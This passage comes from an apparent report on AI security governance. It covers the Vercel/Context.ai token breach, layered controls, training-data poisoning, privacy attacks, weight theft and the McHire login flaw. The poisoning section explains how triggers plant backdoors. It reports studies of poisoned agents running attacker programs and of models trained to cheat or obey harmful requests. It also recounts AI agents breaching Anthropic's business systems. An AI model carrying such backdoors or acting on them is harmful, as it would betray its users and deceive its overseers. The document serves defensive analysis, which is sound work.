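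That is a reasonable inference, but Hudson Rock can only count the infections it knows about. It also sells early warnings of stolen logins, which it says would have prevented the breach. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin as one of its sources, but Context.ai's April 19 statement doesn't mention any infection. Early accounts of a breach often contain errors. Trend Micro corrected its first version, which put the intruder's stay at 22 months when the evidence supported about two.

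Stolen keys may have been circulating before Vercel warned anyone. One customer said OpenAI sent an alert on April 10 about a leaked key that had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single public report, and the report doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the breach by that date.

The seller's claims deserve the least trust. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, advertised Vercel data on a forum. TechRadar's *'We've identified a security incident'* reports that the seller offered source code and 580 employee records for $2 million, while The Record describes the $2 million as a ransom demand. The seller also said the data could be used for "the largest supply chain attack ever", according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). The real ShinyHunters denied involvement, and The Hacker News (2026)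 quoted a Google analyst who thought the seller was probably an imposter.

Nobody has publicly verified what the seller had. The most alarming possibility was that the attacker had tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes for other developers. Vercel checked for this with GitHub, Microsoft and others and found no sign of it. Its bulletin does not address the alleged employee records.

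### Which controls would have broken the chain

The table assigns each step to one source of risk. The download at Context.ai rests on Hudson Rock's inference.

| Step | Source of risk | Control that could have broken the chain | Who could have set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel employee grants "Allow All" to an outside AI tool | User behaviour | Granting fewer permissions, or using an account without work data | The employee |
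| Vercel's Google settings accept the grant | Governance lapse | Blocking apps that no administrator has reviewed | Vercel's Google administrators |
| Context.ai employee downloads malware | User behaviour | Blocking unapproved software on computers that hold company logins | Context.ai |
| Intruder copies tokens from Context.ai | Technical attack | Tighter access to tokens, and cancelling them all once the intrusion was known | Context.ai |
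| Attacker moves from the Google account into Vercel's internal systems | Technical attack | Unclear, perhaps a separate login for internal systems | Vercel |
| Customers' secrets remain readable after saving | Exposed data | Making variables sensitive by default or by team policy | Vercel, or the owner of each customer's team |

The Google setting is the clearest missed opportunity. Administrators can let employees connect any outside app that hasn't been reviewed (the default), only those that ask for basic profile information, or none. They can also restrict a service such as Gmail or Drive, which cancels the tokens of every app they haven't marked as trusted. Vercel could therefore have prevented the grant, or cancelled it months later, without knowing about Context.ai.

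If Context.ai described Vercel's settings correctly, the loss meets all three parts of the test for a governance failure. Vercel had authority over its own Workspace. It could have known of the risk, because the Salesloft thefts had been in the news eight months earlier. Blocking access would have been a modest burden, since an employee who is blocked can ask an administrator for approval. The setting would not have helped if an administrator had approved the request, so its value depends on how well someone reviews the supplier. Google shares some responsibility because it chose a default that allows access until a customer blocks it.

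Context.ai's omission is harder to judge. A company that finds an intruder within reach of its users' tokens should assume the intruder has taken them and cancel them all. But Trend Micro dates the first use of the stolen token to March as well. Cancelling the tokens then might have been too late to keep the attacker out of the employee's Google account, though it could still have ended the attacker's access sooner.

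Vercel's customers could have protected themselves. *Sensitive Environment Variables*, Vercel's documentation from September 2024, explains how a team's owner could make every new variable for live and preview versions of a site sensitive. But relying on thousands of customers to find a setting is a poor way to protect them when the platform can change the default for everybody. Sensitive variables are less convenient for developers, who can't look up a saved value later. Vercel evidently found that acceptable, since it announced a new default the day after it disclosed the breach.

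Accounts differ on how much the attacker's skill mattered. Vercel called the attacker highly sophisticated, citing the speed of the attack and the attacker's knowledge of its products, and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected help from AI. The Hacker News quoted Jaime Blasco, the technology chief of Nudge Security, as saying, "None of this required a novel AI attack technique." Vercel had just lost its customers' secrets and had an obvious interest in describing the attacker as formidable, but both could be right about different parts of the attack. A stolen token was enough to get into Vercel's Workspace, whereas getting from there to customers' variables may have taken real skill. Vercel hasn't explained how the attacker did that, so this breach supports the claim about governance more strongly for the initial entry than for the move from Workspace to the variables.

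### What the two companies changed

Context.ai had already shut down the consumer product. It also added more encryption and monitoring to its remaining AWS environment, strengthened authentication and improved the separation between systems. Context.ai says the incident did not affect its business product, which runs in customers' own environments.

Vercel's changes mostly concerned environment variables. It added a page where a team can see all its variables, and made the activity log easier to use. Its command-line tool started marking variables for live and preview versions as sensitive unless the developer opted out, according to the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0*.

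Vercel later replaced the sensitive setting with two types, Config and Secret, according to its announcement *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. Team members can read a Config value after saving it, but not a Secret. At the same time, Vercel deprecated the policy that let an owner make every value sensitive, because it covered harmless settings as well as passwords. A new optional policy, described in Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, requires each secret in the live version to differ from the one used in testing, so a secret leaked from a test system won't open the live one. Having to choose a type should make developers think about each value, but one careless choice of Config can leave a password readable, and owners are losing the policy that guarded against this.

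Vercel said it had deployed protective measures and extended its monitoring. Its bulletin does not report any change to which outside apps Vercel employees may connect to their Google accounts.

### Controls that share a cause

Help Net Security quoted Rauch as saying that Vercel encrypted all customers' variables at rest and had "numerous defense-in-depth mechanisms". Trend Micro's analysis attributes the opposite claim about encryption to him, but Vercel's bulletin supports the quotation, since the attacker had to decrypt the variables. Encryption at rest protects data if someone steals the disk, but it does little against an attacker who controls an account that can request decrypted data.

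The usual protections for a Google account, which are a strong password, a second factor and an alert about unusual logins, all work when someone logs in. Someone who holds a valid token doesn't need to log in and so bypasses all three. This is a common cause, meaning one condition that makes several controls fail together. An organisation that counts its layers of protection without looking for common causes will overestimate its security.

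A common cause can also lie with a supplier. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to hosts, the companies that run AI models, and identifies which services qualify for zero data retention, meaning the host does not keep customers' prompts. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that attackers had stolen prompts from three hosts, after which OpenRouter ended the eligibility of 125 endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach a model. A customer that spread its work across several eligible hosts would still have depended on OpenRouter's judgement for all of them.

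### A worked example

In an invented example, a firm protects its AI tools with three controls: an approval step, a limit on permissions and a monitoring system. Each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, so an attack has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of the firm's AI tools are missing from its inventory, the list of tools that it knows it uses. Nobody approves, limits or monitors those tools, so an attack on one of them always succeeds. For an attack on a tool picked at random, the joint failure rate is the 5% chance of hitting an unlisted tool, plus the 95% chance of hitting a listed one multiplied by the 0.1% chance that all its controls fail:

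0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

The firm's real risk is therefore about 51 times what it would calculate by multiplying the three failure rates. Improving the controls hardly helps.

| Change | Calculation | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 | 5.10% |
| Each control fails half as often | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000125 | 5.01% |
| The firm adds a fourth control that fails 10% of the time | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 | 5.01% |
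| The firm halves the share of unlisted tools | 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.001 | 2.60% |
| The firm lists and protects every tool | 0.001 | 0.10% |

The joint failure rate is *u* + (1 − *u*) × *fⁿ*, where *u* is the share of tools that are unlisted, *f* is each control's failure rate and *n* is the number of controls. Adding controls shrinks only the second term, so it can't bring the joint failure rate below *u*. In the example, unlisted tools account for about 98% of the successful attacks. The two terms would be equal only if about one tool in a thousand were unlisted, and few firms could be confident that their list is that complete.

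### Where the model misleads

The calculation makes four assumptions, none of which is quite true: attacks hit tools at random, all tools are equally valuable, the three controls on listed tools fail independently, and unlisted tools have no controls.

Attackers choose their targets, so *u* should be the share of attacks that hit unlisted tools. If unlisted tools make up 5% of all tools but attract 20% of the attacks, the joint failure rate is about 20%. If they attract only 1%, it is about 1.1%. An outsider usually can't see which tools a firm has listed, but small suppliers that hold many customers' tokens are attractive anyway. Vercel believed that the break-in at Context.ai potentially affected the tool's hundreds of users across many organisations. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* quoted Rauch as saying that the attacker had also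 been active beyond Context.ai, spreading malware to collect valuable tokens. Closing one route may therefore send such an attacker to another. The thefts have continued. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that hackers were stealing access tokens for AI services to use the models at the owners' expense.

Differences in value can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a firm has 200 tools, ten of them unlisted, and each tool faces one attack a year. A successful attack costs $1,000 on an unlisted tool and $1 million on a listed one. The expected loss is $10,000 a year from the unlisted tools and $190,000 from the listed ones. Halving the controls' failure rates now cuts the total from $200,000 to about $34,000, while listing and protecting half of the unlisted tools saves only about $5,000. But a tool's price or popularity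 doesn't reliably indicate its value to an attacker. One employee opened a way into Vercel by signing up for a presentation tool with "Allow All" permissions.

The assumption of independence probably makes the listed tools look too safe. If the same overworked administrator approves the tools, sets their permissions and reads the alerts, all three controls can weaken at once. The assumption about unlisted tools makes them look too risky, because some protections, such as blocking every unreviewed app by default, work without an inventory.

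An inventory also stops nothing by itself. The rate stays at 5.1% unless the firm gives the newly listed tools the same three controls as the others, which lowers it to 2.6%. Google's console shows administrators which outside apps have accessed employees' data, with the number of users and the permissions requested. These details normally appear within two days, so Vercel's administrators should have been able to find Context.ai's app on the list, but someone still needed to read it and act on it.

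### When governance is sound

Some attacks would succeed against a well-run organisation, though a clean example is hard to find. On July 25, 2026, three security researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, through which they could reach the company's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains how they combined a memory flaw in a program that decodes images with a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one login open several services. They got in through image uploads on OpenAI's public forum and proved their access by submitting a proposed change to the code.

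The attack took considerable skill, and OpenAI could hardly have inspected every image decoder that its forum software relied on. But the researchers describe the sign-on flaw as a misconfiguration, and OpenAI had authority over the configuration. The attack also depended on a security fix that Debian, a widely used operating system, had failed to carry over to its own version of the decoder. The break-in combined a new attack with ordinary lapses by OpenAI and others.

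A flaw that came to light in September 2026 provides a cleaner example, although the attack described here is hypothetical. The flaw affected the official Python library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), a malicious server could redirect the exchange that sets up an OAuth grant and steal the credentials.

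Suppose the furniture shop uses this library to connect its assistant to a delivery company. The shop has listed the connection, checked the supplier, limited the grant to reading delivery dates and installed every available update. An attacker who has discovered the flaw before anyone else breaks into the delivery company's server and steals the credentials when the shop renews its grant. As with the unknown flaw that exposed the shop's stored chats, the theft is not a governance failure, and because the grant is narrow, the attacker can read only delivery dates. If the shop were still running the old library three months after the fix came out, the same theft would be a governance failure.

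## Training: poisoned data, leaked data and stolen models

An organisation that learns of a flaw in a software library can install a corrected version. A fault that enters a model during training is harder to remove, because its effects are spread across billions of weights and nobody can simply pick out the faulty ones. Training data can also leak, and the finished model can be stolen. In each case the decisions that matter come early, when someone chooses which data to collect, who may change them and where to keep the results.

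### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a document. When it predicts badly, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the real continuation more likely. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this process by supplying documents in which the behaviour they want always follows the same unusual phrase, called the trigger. The small adjustments add up until the phrase alone brings on the behaviour. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the phrase, so the rest of the training data does little to undo the link. The model now has a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

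Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. On that view, larger models should be safer because they train on more text, which shrinks the attacker's share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They trained 72 models in all, including some with half or double the usual amount of text.

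They trained the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of the data.

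Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to the furniture shop. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate.

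Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly objects that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the general training text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they kept training one poisoned model on clean text, its backdoor, which made it switch to German, slowly weakened.

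### What follow-up work found in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, poisoned at most 0.1% of that text, and then used only clean data to turn the models into AI agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agents download and run a program of the attacker's choosing when given a trigger. With the trigger, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, produced the malicious command on 92.7% of test requests, against 13.1% for the smallest. Without it, the agents almost never produced the command. The poisoned models also scored about the same as clean ones on tests of general ability, so a buyer who ran only those tests would not notice the backdoor.

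Hu and colleagues arrived at the 92.7% figure by giving the agent 32 attempts at each request and counting a success if any one of them produced the command. That is reasonable for an attacker who can wait for many users, but the chance of success on a single attempt is much lower. The trigger was also an ordinary kind of text that appeared in users' own requests. When the trigger was instead a rare string hidden in other material, the attack worked on only 10.5% of requests.

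The attack also used a large amount of poison, roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the text. When the researchers cut this to 2,500 documents, using the rare string, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in single training runs. Training a model to take a dangerous action therefore seems to require far more poison than training it to produce gibberish, at least in models of this size, and leading models are much larger.

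Whether an outsider can get that much text into a training set is a separate matter. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments that an attacker posts under other people's web pages. They simulated the posting so as not to harm real sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comment sections, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material:

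0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. But the comparison with the 2025 experiment overstates the strength of this attack, because 250 comments contain much less poisoned text than 250 of the experiment's documents. The planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

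The two studies from 2026 also reached different results on model size. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model eleven times larger kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more. The difference may come from the behaviours tested. Later training on ordinary conversations can correct a general preference, but it seldom affects a rule that applies only when a trigger appears. It is too early to assume that scale either cures poisoning or makes it worse.

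Some deliberately faulty material has already reached training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Poison Fountain gives crawlers text and code that look normal but contain errors. Other tools, known as tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers take text from, stored 564 distinct documents from three sites serving such material, only 14 of them from Poison Fountain. One tarpit page had also entered FineWeb, a published training dataset.

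These numbers are tiny, and the documents contain mistakes and nonsense but no reported trigger. The finding about filters is more troubling. Human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public filtering process, compared with 95.0% of real code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such filters check a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

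### Controls on training data

Poisoned data reaches the general model because the supplier chose to train on unvetted web pages. The furniture shop makes a similar choice when it fine-tunes its assistant on old support chats. Customers wrote one side of every chat, so anyone who opened the chat window could have written some of the training data.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends most of the usual controls. Each control stops some threats but misses others.

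| Control | What it catches | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Source register, a log of where each item came from and who changed it | Data from unknown sources | Poison from a reputable source, such as a comment on a newspaper's site |
| Hash, a short code computed from a file | Any change since someone computed the code | Poison that was already in the file |
| Digital signature on each version | Changes by anyone without an authorised key | Changes by a dishonest employee, or by a thief who has the key |
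| Restricted write access | Tampering by outsiders and most staff | Poison in text that outsiders supply by design, such as chats |
| Approval before retraining | Data that nobody has checked, and training runs that nobody planned | A backdoor whose trigger the approver doesn't know |

Hashes work best against split-view poisoning. Some datasets are only lists of links, and the linked pages can change after the curator has looked at them. An attacker can buy expired web addresses and put new content there, which according to the NSA can cost as little as $60. If the curator publishes a hash for every item, anyone who downloads the dataset can discard items that no longer match their hashes.

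Crawled web pages have no such original to compare against. NSA suggests trusting an item, such as a picture and its caption, only if it appears on many different sites, and advises organisations that can't check crawled data not to use it. The furniture shop doesn't crawl the web, but its supplier probably does. NSA wants model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised material. A supplier that never checked its data could honestly sign that certificate, so the shop should also ask how the supplier filters its data and ask for its test results.

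A source register makes it easier to recover from poisoned data, though it can't detect the poison. If the shop discovers that one group of accounts planted hundreds of strange chats, it can use the register to find which versions of the assistant were trained on them. Without a register, the shop would have to distrust every version.

The 2025 experiment gave reason to doubt NSA's advice to add enough clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that extra clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model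 gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always contain both the name and the number task, so training can't separate the effects of the two and tends to link the hidden trait to the task. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the trait, so only the name predicts the trait. The same thing happened, more weakly, with a harmful trait. A model trained on examples of cheating on tasks, each paired with an instruction that invited it, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when it received that instruction again. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%.

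The experiments used small models and carefully matched data, and unrelated clean data did not produce the effect. Even so, a reviewer who tests two datasets separately could approve both and miss a backdoor that appears only when the shop combines them. The approval should therefore cover the final mixture and the model trained on it.

Poisoning is a governance failure only in some of these cases. The NSA calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and says it is impractical to prescribe precise methods, so a supplier that has good filters but misses a few hundred well-disguised documents has not clearly failed. It is a governance failure if the shop retrains its assistant every week on raw chats and nobody reads even a sample. The shop controls that process, poisoning is on every standard list of attacks, and reading a sample would take only an hour.

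### What a model gives away about its data

The shop's chats can also leak through the model. Training is supposed to teach the assistant general patterns, such as how staff explain a late delivery, but it can also make the model memorise particular passages almost word for word. Memorisation is more likely when the same text appears many times or when a passage is very unusual. A customer who types the beginning of somebody else's complaint might get the rest of it back, including the address.

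The decision to upload the chats unaltered lets this happen. NSA recommends masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones, so that the assistant can learn what addresses look like without being trained on real ones. NSA also recommends removing duplicates, mainly for accuracy, but this should reduce memorisation too.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Models are usually more confident about text they have trained on, so the attacker measures the model's confidence in the record and infers that it was in the training data if the confidence is above some threshold. How much this reveals depends on the data. For example, if a debt-advice charity had trained the model on its clients' letters, finding that a letter was in the training data would reveal that its writer had been in debt.

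Researchers measure such an attack by the attacker's advantage:

advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly flags. Random guessing has an advantage of zero, and a perfect attack has an advantage of one, or 100 percentage points.

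Suppose an attacker has 100,000 leaked customer emails, and the shop used 1,000 of them for training. Here are two possible attacks.

| | Broad attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0.01% |
| Advantage | 40 points | 4.99 points |
| Training emails flagged | 600 | 50 |
| Other emails flagged | 19,800 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2.9% | about 83% |

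The broad attack has eight times the advantage of the cautious one, but its flags are nearly always wrong because far more emails are outside the training data than in it. The cautious attack finds few people but is usually right about them, so it is the greater threat to those people. An organisation testing its own model should therefore look at both rates as well as the difference between them.

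Differential privacy puts a ceiling on the advantage, whatever method the attacker uses. The developer adds random noise during training, so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e^ε*. The number *ε*, called the privacy budget, is smaller when there is more noise. In the strictest version of the method, the true positive rate can be at most *e^ε* times the false positive rate, and the same limit applies to the rates of correct and incorrect "no" answers. Together these limits give:

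advantage ≤ (*e^ε* − 1) / (*e^ε* + 1)

With *ε* = 1 the attacker's advantage can't exceed about 46 percentage points, and with *ε* = 0.1 it can't exceed 5. The noise also reduces accuracy, as NSA warns, because it hides patterns that the shop wants the assistant to learn. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so a customer who complained forty times has much weaker protection unless the developer treats all forty complaints as one record.

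Model inversion doesn't require the attacker to have a record to begin with. NSA defines it as analysing a model's output patterns to uncover details of its training data. For example, an attacker with access to a face-recognition model can keep adjusting an image until the model is as confident as possible that it shows a certain person. The result may be a rough likeness of a face the attacker has never seen. Inversion usually recovers something typical of the data, unlike memorisation, which reproduces an actual passage.

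Training material can also leak without any of these attacks. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, kept documents from projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were labelled "confidential". Outsiders could also edit some of the files, which made tampering possible. Scale AI said afterwards that it had disabled public sharing from the systems it managed.

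This easily meets the test for a governance failure. Scale AI had authority over the setting, the danger of open links was well known, and the company was able to turn off public sharing once journalists asked about it. Its clients share some responsibility if their contracts didn't forbid open links or if they never checked.

### Why developers guard the weights

A model's weights are the product of the data, computing time and research that went into training it. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for any of that, and the developer can't recall the copy. The developer's usage limits, logs and account bans work on its own servers, so they don't apply to the copy, and a thief can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

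SecurityWeek pointed out that an intruder can also copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out. Criminals who stole a bank's fraud-detection model could study it to learn which payments it misses. Someone who tampered with the weights of a model that controls a factory process could disrupt production without stealing anything.

The furniture shop is more likely to encounter tampering in a file it downloads. Some model files, notably those in Python's pickle format, can contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. Such a file can install malicious software before anyone uses the model. Safer formats, such as safetensors, store only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, which prevents this attack, but the numbers may still contain a backdoor. A matching hash proves that the shop has the file the publisher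 released, but not that the publisher is honest or that the engineer didn't pick a lookalike account with a slightly different name.

The governance failure is usually the decision to let any engineer download any model onto a computer that can access customers' orders. The shop could require a safe file format, open new files on an isolated machine first, and name one person to approve publishers. The NSA also advises buyers to be cautious about a model whose developer gives no assurances about its training data.

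### Security levels for weights

The best-known scheme for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 for RAND, a US research organisation. The paper identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system should withstand.

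| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels describe attackers, so an engineer can't tell from them exactly what to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, is an attempt to turn the highest level into requirements for data centres.

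Developers have adopted parts of this approach in voluntary commitments. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended security levels based on RAND's for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote its own standard to stop criminal groups and most insiders, and applied it in May 2025 to a model called Claude Opus 4. The standard excluded states that target the company specifically. It also excluded insiders with standing access to the systems that handle weights, which is a large exclusion because those people are best placed to steal the weights.

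The methods behind a model are harder to contain than its weights. Weights are files, so a developer can count them, lock them up and monitor its network for large outgoing transfers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to these methods and lists 44 ways to attack them. Some of this know-how can leak through "a brief conversation or an observed screen", which monitoring for large transfers would not detect.

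### The recorder at OpenAI

In an October 2026 criminal case, US officials charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted.

*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations. According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found the recorder on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around September 28 and that its contents were encrypted. The engineer, who had joined in July 2025, allegedly had no authority to enter that room or attend meetings there. Before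 the device appeared, the engineer had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. On October 5, the engineer allegedly went into the room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found the engineer's bag with a second, similar recorder inside. The engineer was arrested on October 9.

TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. But the microphone was behind a television in a room that regularly hosted talks about unpublished research and product plans, and a recording of those talks could be valuable even without the weights.

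If the allegations are true, OpenAI's rule about who could use the room didn't keep the engineer out. A lock that opens only for authorised badges would cost very little compared with the value of the secrets discussed inside. It isn't clear from the public account whether the room had one, or whether somebody held the door. OpenAI may have left the room accessible after the discovery to see who came back, which could explain the visit five days later, on October 5. Staff found the device within about two days, so detection worked better than prevention. The size of the loss won't be clear until someone establishes what the recorder captured.

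In cases like this, background checks and strong passwords do little, because the employee has a legitimate reason to be in the building. Narrower controls help, such as limiting each person to the rooms and files the job requires, requiring two people to approve any export of weights, and making sure that somebody notices unusual questions about where executives meet. These controls also slow research by making it harder for researchers to talk freely and look at each other's experiments.

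### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In the other event that month, Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that they got in through software made by other companies. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages.

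Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. The two companies agree that outsiders got in but disagree about the rest. Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, under which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral said that it had followed the standards of security research. Cathedral has an interest in making the intrusion look serious, and Anthropic in making it look minor.

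Anthropic chose the suppliers and decided what their software could reach, so it had authority over at least part of the route. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* describes Cathedral's findings as flaws in the outside software. If nobody knew of those flaws and no fix existed, Anthropic could not have been expected to close them, as with the shop's unknown flaw. If fixes were available or the software was badly configured, the entry was a governance failure. It isn't clear from the public accounts which was the case.

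According to Anthropic, an intruder who could read staff messages couldn't get to the model weights, which suggests that the company kept its business systems separate from the systems that hold its models. That separation is also a governance decision, and here it seems to have held. But the incident is only modest evidence that it works, because Cathedral's researchers were looking for flaws to report. A hostile state with the same access might have spent months using stolen messages to deceive someone who could reach the weights.

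A break-in through several companies' software used to require a capable team, so a victim could reasonably call the attacker sophisticated. If a startup's agents can now do the same in 12 hours, organisations should expect ordinary criminals to try it soon. By the end of 2026, it may be fair to blame a company for not preparing for an attack that it could have been excused for missing in 2024.

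## Deployment: approval, supplier checks and configuration

The furniture shop now has a fine-tuned assistant that handles delivery questions well in the office. Before customers can use it, someone must decide which systems it may reach, what tests it has to pass and who is responsible for it afterwards. Mistakes at this stage are easier to correct than a poisoned model, because most are settings that an engineer can change in minutes. They are also easier for an outsider to find, sometimes with only a web browser.

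### From proposal to release

A thorough approval process has eight steps, though many organisations combine some of them.

| Step | Information needed | Decision | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | The proposal, its purpose and its parts | Who owns each part | Staff skip it for tools that run in a browser |
| Risk rating | The data involved and the actions the system can take | How much scrutiny the proposal needs | The team that wants the tool rates it, and nobody rates it again |
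| Supplier review | Contract, audit reports, answers to questions | Whether to use the supplier, and on what terms | The buyer reads a certificate once and never asks again |
| Security testing | The complete system in a realistic setting | Which flaws to fix before release | Testers examine only the model, or stop after the launch |
| Configuration | Default settings and test results | Which settings go live | Engineers keep settings meant for development |
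| Access limits | The tasks the system must perform | Which data and tools it can reach | An engineer grants everything to save time |
| Sign-off | The results of the earlier steps | Whether to release, and which risks to accept | The person with a launch deadline signs |
| Change approval | A proposed new prompt, tool, model or setting | Whether to allow it, and what to test again | One person changes the live system directly |

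An inventory can miss AI tools on consumer websites because nobody installs them. Salahuddin and colleagues point out that these tools don't appear on standard asset registers. An inventory can also be too coarse. A single entry for the shop's "chat assistant" could leave nobody in charge of the chat logs. OWASP advises drawing how data, instructions and actions flow through a system, listing the parts at each point, and assigning every part to an owner or supplier. The shop would need separate entries for the model, the system prompt, the index of help pages, the order database, the refund tool and the chat logs.

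It is also easiest to drop the idea at the proposal stage. OWASP suggests asking whether AI is the right technology, since removing an unnecessary AI component removes its AI risks. If most customers only want to know when their sofa will arrive, an ordinary tracking page can show them.

The risk rating is especially important because a system with a low rating may skip supplier review and most of the testing, so one wrong rating can cause several failures. Ratings also go out of date. The shop might rightly rate its assistant as low-risk in January, when the assistant only quotes the help pages, and then connect it to the refund tool in March without reviewing the rating.

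### Supplier review and the McHire login

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a site where a chatbot called Olivia collects applicants' details. Paradox.ai supplies the site. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025), the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe finding a login link meant for Paradox staff. They typed 123456 as both the username and the password, and gained administrator access to a test restaurant.

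They then applied for a job at that restaurant and saw that the site retrieved their application by its record number, about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, they received another applicant's name and contact details, and a token for logging in as that person. The server checked that they had logged in, but not whether they were entitled to see that record.

Carroll and Curry say that more than 64 million applicants were exposed. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) reports that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no candidate's personal information, which implies a lower number. Paradox also says that the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details, and that nobody else had used the account. Both sides agree that the login gave access to every chat in the McDonald's system.

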